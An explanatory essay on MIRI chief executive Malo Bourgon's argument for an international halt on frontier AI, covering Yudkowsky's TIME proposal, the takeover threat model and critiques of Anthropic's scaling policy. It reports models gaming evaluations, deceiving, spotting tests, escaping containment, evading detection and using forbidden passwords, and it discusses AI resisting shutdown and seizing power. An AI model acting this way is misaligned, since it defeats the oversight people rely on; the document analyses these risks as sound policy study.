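# Malo Bourgon's case for an international halt on frontier AI development

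## From Yudkowsky's TIME article to Bourgon's position

Malo Bourgon is the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He argues that if companies keep building more capable general AI with today's methods, people will lose control of it. He thinks neither the companies' own safety policies nor ordinary regulation can prevent this, so governments should give themselves the means to stop such development everywhere. His position grew out of a much blunter proposal that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME in March 2023.

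Bourgon grew up in Ontario and, according to MIRI's *Malo Bourgon*, joined the institute in 2012, shortly after a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph. He came to the subject more as an organiser than a theorist. When he became chief operating officer in 2016, MIRI credited him with setting up nearly every system it ran on, alone or with a colleague. He became chief executive in 2023.

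### The basic terms

Bourgon uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is better than any human, and probably all humans together, at every cognitive task. He acknowledged in an interview with Greenberg (2026), *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, that the term has no standard definition. The gap he has in mind between superintelligence and humans is more like the gap between a person and a mouse than the one between Einstein and the average person.

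Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the work of building still more capable ones. Developers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network produces useful output, rather than writing the system itself line by line. One complete run of this process is a training run, and the computing power it uses is its compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Compute depends on expensive specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, a submission to the US Senate, Bourgon (2023) called compute the main hard-to-obtain ingredient in the recent growth of general AI, which is why every proposal that follows involves it.

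Alignment is the problem of making the goals and actions of AI systems reliably match what people intend. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Bourgon expects this if developers build superintelligence without solving alignment. A halt is an internationally enforced stop to training more capable general AI, with existing systems left in use. An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to impose a halt, which governments could hold for years without using.

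House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) records that Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer who testified beside Bourgon in Ottawa in November 2025, doubted that a moratorium on superintelligence would be wise, because nobody can define the technology. His objection is stronger against a law that bans superintelligence by name than against a compute limit set in FLOP. Such a limit needs no definition of intelligence, though someone still has to guess how much compute is too much.

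### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

For most of its history, MIRI was an unlikely source of political demands. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It later pursued mathematical research on the foundations of intelligent agents, and in 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

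They were no more hopeful about politics. In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem". He advised people who were hopeful about policy to first win a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous), which he considered easier. When a reader later compared these views with the TIME article, Yudkowsky replied that he was still not very optimistic about policy: "There is just nothing else left."

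Yudkowsky wrote the article in response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, which asked developers to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He thought this was far too little. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman intelligence safe, meaning only that it would not kill everyone, could take at least half as long. The first critical attempt would have to succeed, because failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it as engineers normally do. He knew of no plan for achieving this. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, which he considered reason enough to panic. He wrote that he would have backed the pause if there had been a plan that needed only six months.

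He asked instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the compute that anyone may use to train a system. The cap would fall over the years because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. He might exempt only systems trained solely on problems in biology and never on text from the internet, but he would drop that exemption at once if it complicated the agreement. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear exchange.

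The airstrike passage drew the sharpest criticism. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objects that China or the United States would treat an attack on a data centre on its soil as the start of a war, and that a full nuclear exchange between them would kill billions. It adds that nuclear weapons already exist, while the AI that Yudkowsky fears is hypothetical. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one reader objected to pre-emptive strikes that could hit even nuclear powers, and took the proposal as a warning against naive utilitarianism.

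Yudkowsky answered in two addenda to the version on LessWrong, an online forum. On 30 March he distinguished lawful force from violence. He wrote that every law and every effective treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had been explicit about its use so that opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth it. On 31 March, after Vice accused him of threatening nuclear strikes, he denied having proposed any. Treaty members would use conventional weapons, and he accepted the risk that the other side might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance ready to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary, though he offered Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

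Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) explained why he had mentioned airstrikes. He said that critics would have called him naive about treaties if he had left enforcement out, and that states can blunder into war when they do not know in advance what will trigger a military response. He also rejected private violence against AI companies because he thought it would harm the cause and could not work, since the other companies would carry on.

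Yudkowsky's clarifications answer the charge about nuclear first strikes but not the worry about escalation, a risk he openly accepts. The danger depends a good deal on which countries have joined. In his own examples, the United States and China are on the same side and Russia or North Korea is the holdout, which is already dangerous. Vice's example, a strike by the US or China on the other, could arise only if one of them stayed out or cheated. The two countries would therefore have to reach an understanding before enforcing a halt against anyone else. The article offers little guidance on how to reach one, beyond the advice that China must see that the US is not seeking an advantage.

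### MIRI's change of strategy

*April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reported that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. This and similar reactions changed how much MIRI thought politics could do.

Bourgon set out the reasoning in a strategy update in January 2024. The institute had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the median forecast in an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers put artificial general intelligence nine years away. Over the same months, the institute had become more hopeful about governments, though from a very low base. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural-network methods behind current AI, had warned the public. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and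 Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December 2023, Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe.

As part of the same shift, MIRI announced in October 2023 that Bourgon would replace Soares as chief executive. Soares said that morale had been low, that he had seen few hopeful paths, and that Bourgon was better placed to use the new political openings. Yudkowsky became chair of the board at the same time, in recognition of the weight his views already carried there.

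The update gave MIRI three objectives:

- Policy: to raise the chance that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands.
- Communications: to explain MIRI's view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy aim.
- Research: to continue some technical alignment work, and to add research that supports the policy and communications goals.

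Bourgon expected the first two to take priority over the third. He wrote that policy efforts of this kind seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

One colleague dissented in a footnote to the update. The colleague argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term, and that MIRI should direct it towards safety standards and other technical questions that regulators face. In the colleague's view, solid technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and company decision makers were scarcer than philosophical arguments for the public. The colleague also doubted that much regulation would come within one to three years. MIRI moved partway towards the colleague's position on research. By April 2024, Stewart reported, it was building a team of five to eight people for technical research on AI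 governance.

Most readers who replied to the update online welcomed it, though some asked how an institute that had hired people for technical ability would manage in politics. One expected a net loss because MIRI would probably gain little political influence and would only dissuade people from technical research. The reader cited the enthusiastic replies, arguing that the people who agreed with the turn probably had no political power to carry it out but might have been useful on the technical problem.

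This was a prediction, and the replies to a single post are weak evidence for it. There is only a small record so far on the political half. Bourgon has made his case to legislators in two countries. By Yudkowsky's account, politicians asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad, and they later added a restriction on GPU exports. He thinks it plausible that his words had some effect. No government has adopted a halt. On the other half, nobody can easily count the researchers who might have taken up alignment but did not.

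### What Bourgon keeps and what he changes

In the update, Bourgon described the TIME moratorium as the minimum that Yudkowsky thinks governments would have to do. He then wrote, for MIRI as a whole, that while the political will for it is lacking, the best policy objective is to build an off switch. The two men are largely answering different questions. Yudkowsky described what would be enough and expected nobody to do it, while Bourgon is looking for something that governments could start on before they are convinced and that would still let them adopt the moratorium later.

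Bourgon's proposal has much in common with Yudkowsky's. Bourgon asked the Senate for an American-led coalition whose members would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor let anyone build it on their territory until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe. He wanted the US to explore an alliance that would confine frontier AI hardware to a limited number of monitored clusters, under the same rules for every signatory and with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The two seemed to differ in 2023, when Yudkowsky wanted the large clusters shut down, but in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he also describes a few data centres under international supervision, as his summary of MIRI's draft treaty.

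Bourgon's first change to Yudkowsky's proposal is the order of events. He wrote that Congress could begin with a registry of advanced chips, better enforcement of export controls and research on how to verify what a computing cluster is being used for. None of these measures stops a training run, but each would make it easier to stop one, and a legislator who doubts the whole idea of superintelligence might still vote for them on ordinary security grounds. The drawback is that companies go on training while governments build this capacity, and superintelligence may be developed before governments are willing to use it.

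He is also more patient about diplomacy. In Canada, he asked a House of Commons committee for little more than that the country start a global conversation and that the House call the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath. He deferred to diplomats on whether the United Nations, the OECD or some other body should host the talks. His Senate statement relies on export controls to deny chips to countries outside a coalition. He mentions airstrikes in neither place, but this doesn't show that he disagrees with Yudkowsky, since the update speaks of an international agreement "with actual teeth", and he told the Canadian committee that states must be able to verify and enforce whatever they agree.

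Bourgon gives the benefits of AI much more space than the TIME article does. He told the same committee that people can keep self-driving cars, today's chatbots and AI tools for drug discovery, and he welcomed an American programme to speed up science with AI. In his view, only the race to systems that exceed humans in every way has to stop. He told Greenberg that he would even welcome superintelligence one day if people could steer it. Here again he is closer to Yudkowsky than he seems, because Yudkowsky grants in the TIME article that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, given enough preparation and new science.

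Bourgon also differs from Yudkowsky in tone. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that "we are all going to die" and quoted his partner's grief over a child's first lost tooth. Bourgon talks about coordination problems and concedes points to his questioners. One reader of the update, who had heard him on a podcast, found him grounded and reasonable and hoped he would nudge Yudkowsky towards the same manner. It is uncertain whether the calmer manner persuades more people, given how many read the blunt article. Bourgon's forecast is no milder, though. He told the Senate that human extinction is the most likely outcome if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment.

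## Why Bourgon thinks superintelligence should not be built yet

Bourgon made much the same argument to the US Senate in 2023, to the Canadian committee in 2025, and in a talk at Yale and an interview with Greenberg in spring 2026. He argues that the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence with methods that leave its goals unknown, and that most goals would give a capable system reasons to resist human control. He adds that test results are weaker evidence of safety once a system recognises that it is being tested, and he finds the resulting risk unacceptable. At Yale he was due to debate Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, over whether to ban superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a travel delay kept Ball away and the debate became a fireside chat, so nobody argued the other side.

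### What the companies are trying to build

Bourgon takes AI companies' stated goals seriously. In Ottawa he quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI on making superintelligence cheap and widely available, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on building "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. He told the Senate in 2023 that once researchers automate a task such as chess, machines soon surpass the best people and stay ahead. He thinks the same pattern applies to scientific research, persuasion and strategies for gaining power. When Greenberg pointed out that the cleverest people do not run the world, Bourgon replied that charisma and persuasion are also skills, and that nothing stops one system from learning them all.

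Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. Reed, who interviewed him, adds that Irving thinks it could also take ten to twenty years.

Bourgon disputes the view that the companies' warnings are hype meant to advertise how powerful their products are. He told Greenberg that a seller would have better ways to advertise a product than to say it could cause human extinction. Such warnings also attract regulators, whom the companies' lobbyists work hard to keep away, and the companies' leaders were writing about the danger before they ran these companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a 38-page essay in which Amodei warned of "real danger" from superhuman AI, and later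 that year MIRI noted that AI chief executives and over a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown. A call to slow down one's own industry is hard to explain as advertising. Bourgon's reply counters the charge of insincerity, but sincere people can still be wrong about what they are building or how dangerous it is.

Guilmain, who objects that nobody can define superintelligence, also told the House of Commons of Canada that laws outlive the technologies they name, citing a procedural code that until recently had rules about fax machines. He would rather lawmakers dealt with generative AI and with risky uses in biometrics, employment and justice. Bourgon answered that the world can have several problems at once. In 2026 he also told Greenberg that MIRI's draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that would not require a definition of superintelligence.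 MIRI set it below the largest runs that companies already carry out, to allow for better algorithms, but Bourgon admits that it is hard to tell where the danger begins.

### Goals that nobody can read

Bourgon told the Senate that developers can see what goes into a neural network and what comes out, but find only trillions of numbers in between. He borrowed Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. In both cases, the designer sets up the process without understanding what it produces. "We're still flying blind," he said at Yale, according to Owens Pierre in *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned*. Developers cannot reliably train a goal into a system, and they cannot check afterwards whether the system adopted it.

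Bourgon's argument depends on developers not knowing which goals their training produces. He does not claim that an AI will want something random, and he told Greenberg that critics who think so misread the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can in principle go with any goal. The thesis only rules out the idea that a smarter system must also be kinder. Developers do have some understanding of their models, however. Greenberg described research in which scientists located the parts of a model that track emotions such as anger, and changed the model's behaviour by intervening on them. Bourgon accepted the correlations but said that nobody yet understands the structures behind them. The Senate statement's "no real understanding" is therefore a little too strong, although locating anger in a network is much easier than working out what a superintelligence would want.

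Bourgon told the House of Commons of Canada that unknown goals are dangerous because very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. It can usually do more with more resources, and it will fail at its present goal if someone replaces that goal with another. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it requires neither malice nor a wish to live. People have driven many species to extinction without hating them, because human aims conflicted with what those animals needed.

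Amodei distrusts this reasoning. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that years of work on messy AI systems have left him "somewhat skeptical of this overly theoretical mode of thinking". Häggström quotes the passage in *Full speed ahead!* and replies that Amodei owes everyone a concrete account of why the prediction would fail in humanity's favour. That is a fair demand, but Bourgon also has more to explain. Power can be useful for most goals, but a system will try to take over only if it cares about results far enough ahead for power to help, and if its chance of success is good enough to make a takeover preferable to cooperation. Greater capability makes success more likely, which helps Bourgon's case, but he says little about how far ahead trained systems will care about results.

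Irving told 80,000 Hours that instrumental convergence is "basically the right story", because it is little more than planning, and companies work hard to train their models to plan. His interviewer raised an argument from Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, that models train on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for them to learn that taking over the world is worthwhile. Irving thought this confused two timescales, because a plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week. He said a model that can write the plan and correct its errors may be able to carry out all of it.

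### What misbehaving agents show

In Ottawa, Bourgon listed models that cheated on evaluations, showed signs of attempted deception in their written reasoning, and increasingly recognised when someone was testing them. He called this behaviour concerning but not catastrophic, and said the examples of plotting came from test environments. The evidence has since become more serious. Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks.

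Bengio traces this to training. Models first learn to imitate text written by people with their own goals. Trial and error then strengthens whatever earned a reward, and human raters sometimes reward flattery or fail to notice a trick. A more capable system is better at finding whatever scores well, so he expects this behaviour could become more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

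These incidents are good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for and that containment can fail, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to take control. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively describes one kind of misbehaviour as "apparent-success-seeking", or trying to look as if it has done well. An agent that deletes files or uses a forbidden password to finish its task may have no plans beyond the task. Irving answers that nobody has a strong argument for why a system that cheats in small ways would start behaving well once it could do something large. He is right that the burden falls on the developers, but the size of the risk is still unknown.

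A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, so a pass gives developers less reason for confidence than it used to, though a failure is still evidence of a problem. This doesn't mean that the models that pass are hiding anything.

### Whether alignment can be solved in time

Bourgon told Greenberg that the companies plan to build AI that automates AI research and then, in the middle of a race, use it to solve the safety problems they cannot solve themselves. He said that many policymakers find this crazy when he explains it. In Irving's more sympathetic account, the companies try to train a good character into each model, have models help supervise the training of stronger ones (a method called scalable oversight), and monitor the results closely for bad behaviour. If a model is good enough to start with, it may guide its own training and that of its successors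 towards still better behaviour, even past the point where people can follow. Irving thinks this "could work".

The main disagreement is about generalisation. Irving recalls that Amodei argued at OpenAI, in about 2018, that a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew. Irving expects a sharp change once systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, and all the evidence so far comes from systems that haven't reached that point. In about 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racism. They then taught it poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones generalise better. Irving partly agreed, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on generalisation as much as the companies do.

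His other example comes from OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the solutions. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and tangled that the honest one could not find the flaw. Irving says that researchers have no good solution to this, and that the same weakness could affect any method in which models help people judge work they cannot check themselves. Reed writes in his summary of the interview that developers notice a failed capabilities experiment and try again, but they may not be able to reverse a serious alignment failure.

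Irving is the more useful source because he is less certain than Bourgon was in 2023. He thinks the companies may succeed but still wants them to slow down now. Bourgon told the Senate that alignment is probably solvable in principle but might take generations. Nobody has shown that it will take that long, or that AI assistance will shorten it to a few years.

### How large a risk is too large

In 2023, Bourgon told the Senate that a loss-of-control scenario "will result" if developers build smarter-than-human AI with anything like current understanding. He now sounds less sure. He told Greenberg that on some days he would put the chance of disaster at 75%, maybe more, and on more hopeful days at 25%. Owens Pierre reports the same range from Yale. These statements are partly consistent, because the 2023 claim assumes that understanding does not improve, while on his hopeful days he thinks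 people will probably work something out. But he also told the Senate that extinction was the "most likely outcome", which is inconsistent with a 25% chance.

He offers no calculation for either figure and says he spends little time trying to make them precise, because he considers anything approaching a double-digit risk to all of civilisation unacceptable. He argues that nobody would happily board an aeroplane with a 25% chance of crashing. Amodei has also put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but his company continues to build frontier AI.

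Past technology scares are a reason to distrust such estimates. Hardy, a member of the Canadian committee, recalled scientists who said that travelling by car at 100 kilometres an hour would kill a person. Bourgon replied that many such warnings were wrong but the one about nuclear weapons was right, and that a machine that automates thinking is fundamentally different from earlier inventions. His reply shows that some warnings are true, but it gives no reason to believe this one. Bourgon himself considers it a tragedy that exaggerated fear slowed nuclear power.

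The aeroplane comparison has another weakness, because a passenger who refuses to board can stay safely at home. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes an average of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if the risk that everyone dies, *x*, is below about 97%, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then greater than 40.

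This compares launching now with never launching, but Bourgon wants to delay superintelligence rather than give it up for good. Waiting helps only if it lowers the risk. If the risk is 25% today and still 25% in ten years, the delay has only postponed it. The table shows how his two figures change over ten years if safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting at 25% | Starting at 75% |
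|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% |
| 1% | 23% | 68% |
| 10% | 9% | 26% |

If a safe superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths at once, an assumption that favors building it quickly, a ten-year wait would mean about 620 million deaths it could have prevented. Among eight billion people, and leaving out births, the wait would still save lives on average if it reduced the risk from 25% to below about 19%, or from 75% to below about 73%. A halt would therefore need fairly rapid safety progress to benefit people now alive if the risk is 25%, as Bourgon thinks on his hopeful days, but almost any progress would be enough at the 75% he estimates on his gloomy days.

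Counting years of life instead of deaths gives a similar pattern. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and nearly fourteen years when it starts at 80%. The same formula gives roughly three years for Bourgon's 25% and thirteen for his 75%. This creates a difficulty for him, because if alignment takes generations, each year of waiting adds little safety. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk.

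Bourgon's best reply is to count people who are not yet born. If extinction also means losing humanity's whole future, a small reduction in risk can justify a long delay. Readers who care only about people alive today have less reason to agree with him. Bostrom deliberately leaves future people out of his paper. Häggström objects to this, and to the paper's failure to address whether most of the world would consent to the gamble.

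People also disagree about when to pause. Bostrom often favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, because researchers learn fastest from studying actual AGI systems. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Bourgon's doubt about where the danger begins counts against this plan, since developers may not notice when they reach the point where they meant to pause.

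More time can help even without new discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also wants a slower transition, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the training methods that keep a system aligned may be two to ten times slower than those that do not, and that a company in a close race cannot accept the delay. He also thinks a stop would hurt the economy less than people fear, because businesses have barely begun to use the models they already have. He expects growth from those models would continue for years, though he concedes that stronger models would produce more.

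## Why he finds company policies and ordinary regulation insufficient

AI companies have responded to the danger with responsible scaling policies, published documents that tie the development of more capable models to safety measures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first one in September 2023. Ten weeks later, Bourgon mentioned it to the Senate as an example of voluntary action by companies and said it would not be enough. He did not discuss the policy's details, but he doubted that any company could keep such a promise once doing so became expensive.

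### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic built its policy from if-then rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company defined levels of capability and, for each level, a set of safeguards that would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still called its 2023 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

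Rules like these can appeal to people who disagree about how large the danger is, since they only have to agree on what should happen if a test reveals it. The rules therefore depend heavily on the tests. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold margin in scale between a tested model and the next threshold, to give early warning. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, and in October 2024 it replaced the number with more general requirements.

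Anthropic also changed its safeguards. In May 2025 it switched on its third level of protections and narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees skilled enough to steal a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the weapons risk at that level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees who could steal one hardly add to it. This may well be correct, but Anthropic was able to rewrite a standard it had to meet.

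### Money and the race

Bourgon told the Senate that the soaring valuations of AI companies showed a "nigh-insurmountable" financial incentive to keep building more capable models, even when those models pose severe risks. He added that voluntary commitments would be "too nascent" to prevent a catastrophe in the short term even if less money were at stake. His claim about the commitments was a prediction, because a ten-week-old policy had no record to judge.

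Bourgon's wider argument is that the problem is one of coordination, which does not depend on companies being greedy. In Ottawa he said that a developer that thinks the risk too great can slow down, but this does not stop anyone else from building the dangerous system. He told Greenberg that if Anthropic or DeepMind stopped, the next company in line would take the lead and would be less cautious. A country that stopped alone would have the same problem with other countries. By his account, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that he would like to go more slowly, and that even a pause might be justified, but that stopping alone would not help. Asked a similar question, Amodei said that he and Hassabis could probably agree to proceed carefully, but that China would not stop.

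Bourgon says that a lone stop "doesn't help much", which is about right. If the leading company is six months ahead and stops, nobody passes its best model for about six months. In a close race the delay is very short, and another company then takes the lead.

He would welcome an agreement among the companies themselves, especially one that included Chinese firms, but he doubts that it would last. He understands from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that competition law may treat a joint slowdown as collusion, so governments would have to act anyway. He also asks whether anyone would let private companies build nuclear weapons because the current companies seem responsible.

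### What regulation can and cannot stop

Bourgon supports a good deal of regulation. He asked the Senate for a federal office with the power to license frontier development. In the meantime, Congress could require companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce. If the results revealed a national security emergency, the institute could stop the project. He pointed out that the October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report the evaluations they ran but did not clearly require them to run any, which gave them a reason not to test. Besides the chip registry, he wanted Congress to clarify who is liable for damage caused by AI and to make rigorous evaluation part of a developer's duty of care.

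These measures would give a government some power to stop dangerous projects on its own territory, but they would not end the race, because a licence binds only companies in its jurisdiction. Bourgon told the Senate that without international coordination, a country that regulates or pauses may drive development to foreign competitors. He told the House of Commons of Canada that liability is a useful tool on the way to more powerful systems but will not remove the incentive to race. Liability makes a company pay only after harm has occurred, and there may be nobody left to sue if the harm is a loss of control.

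Much AI law also targets uses of the technology. Guilmain gave the same committee the example of a small gym that wants AI to give its members feedback on their movements. He said the EU AI Act would require the gym to carry out compliance assessments, keep records and provide human oversight. He was warning about the burden on small firms, but the example also supports Bourgon's case, because rules on what a gym may do with a model don't limit how capable a model someone else may train. Bourgon is content to have most current applications regulated like any other new technology.

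Some laws do regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents or face fines, but it doesn't give the state power to refuse or stop a training run. The EU AI Act is stronger. It requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce their models' large-scale risks, and it lets the European Commission demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But this power covers only the European market. A developer elsewhere could keep training the model and using it internally, and Bourgon expects much of the danger to come from internal use if companies automate their own research.

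### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, so he is defending his own work and his employer's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that many critics judged these policies against a goal they never had. He did not expect companies to pause voluntarily on any large scale. He wanted a public target that would embarrass a company into finishing its safety work, a way to test practices that lawmakers could later require of everyone, and more agreement about which capabilities are dangerous.

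Karnofsky's best example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions. Anthropic wanted to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers developed filters, but these were useful only if many busy teams cooperated. Engineers had to run them cheaply inside the product, other staff had to handle complaints from customers with harmless requests, and partners that offer the models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its current level of resistance without something like the policy, but he is unsure that the result was worth the effort.

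This is good evidence that a written target can change what a company does. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because the filters protect against human misuse and Anthropic could build them while still releasing models. Bourgon's objection is about a safeguard that would require the company to stop.

Karnofsky says that requiring companies to have such a policy is a substantial part of the most promising laws that have passed or come close to passing. GovAI names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that drew on company frameworks. But Karnofsky does not think any government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a measure would slow the industry down, and will more readily require what companies already do.

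He also thinks the old thresholds had a flaw that nobody foresaw. He had imagined a single point at which a company would see that its models were dangerous and could persuade the world to act. In practice there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it activated its third level of protections because it could no longer make a good enough case for low risk. More than nine months later, after much work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that if a company paused in this zone, most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

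The grey zone is a problem for Bourgon too, because a government deciding whether to use an off switch would probably have no better evidence than the companies. But governments can decide who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to show that a model is safe, as Bourgon's proposal to wait for a scientific consensus implies, uncertainty would be a reason to stop. Karnofsky accepts that things might be different if there were strong political will to treat AI like nuclear power, but he does not see that will today.

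Bourgon's last complaint is about incentives inside Anthropic. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross thresholds that called for protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed the line. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

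### What Anthropic gave up

In February 2026 Anthropic removed that pressure by dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even leading states could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that threshold is more modest and consists of ambitious security research, full logs of its internal AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the results. Anthropic aspires to meet the industry-wide recommendations but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

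In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also kept two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second applies if there is strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can show they have contained the risk, and Anthropic will then wait until it matches them. The first promise makes sense even by Bourgon's reasoning, since a leader can use its head start to work on safety without letting a competitor overtake it. But that promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

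The obvious criticism is that Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky answers that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admits, though, that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. People who chose to trust or work for the company on that understanding have a fair grievance, even if pausing alone would have been a mistake. They also have less reason to rely on the new promises. Karnofsky's best reply is that openly revising a rule in advance is more honest than abandoning it when it first hurts the company.

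Anthropic has revised the policy at least four more times since. In version 3.4, in force from July 2026, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where its conditional promises do not apply. This leaves the decision with the company's leadership. Other changes strengthened outside checks a little. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now request an external review and must approve the reviewers.

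Karnofsky goes further than Bourgon did in 2023. He does not believe any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He also thinks "we can't leave this up to the companies".

### Is the race a coordination problem?

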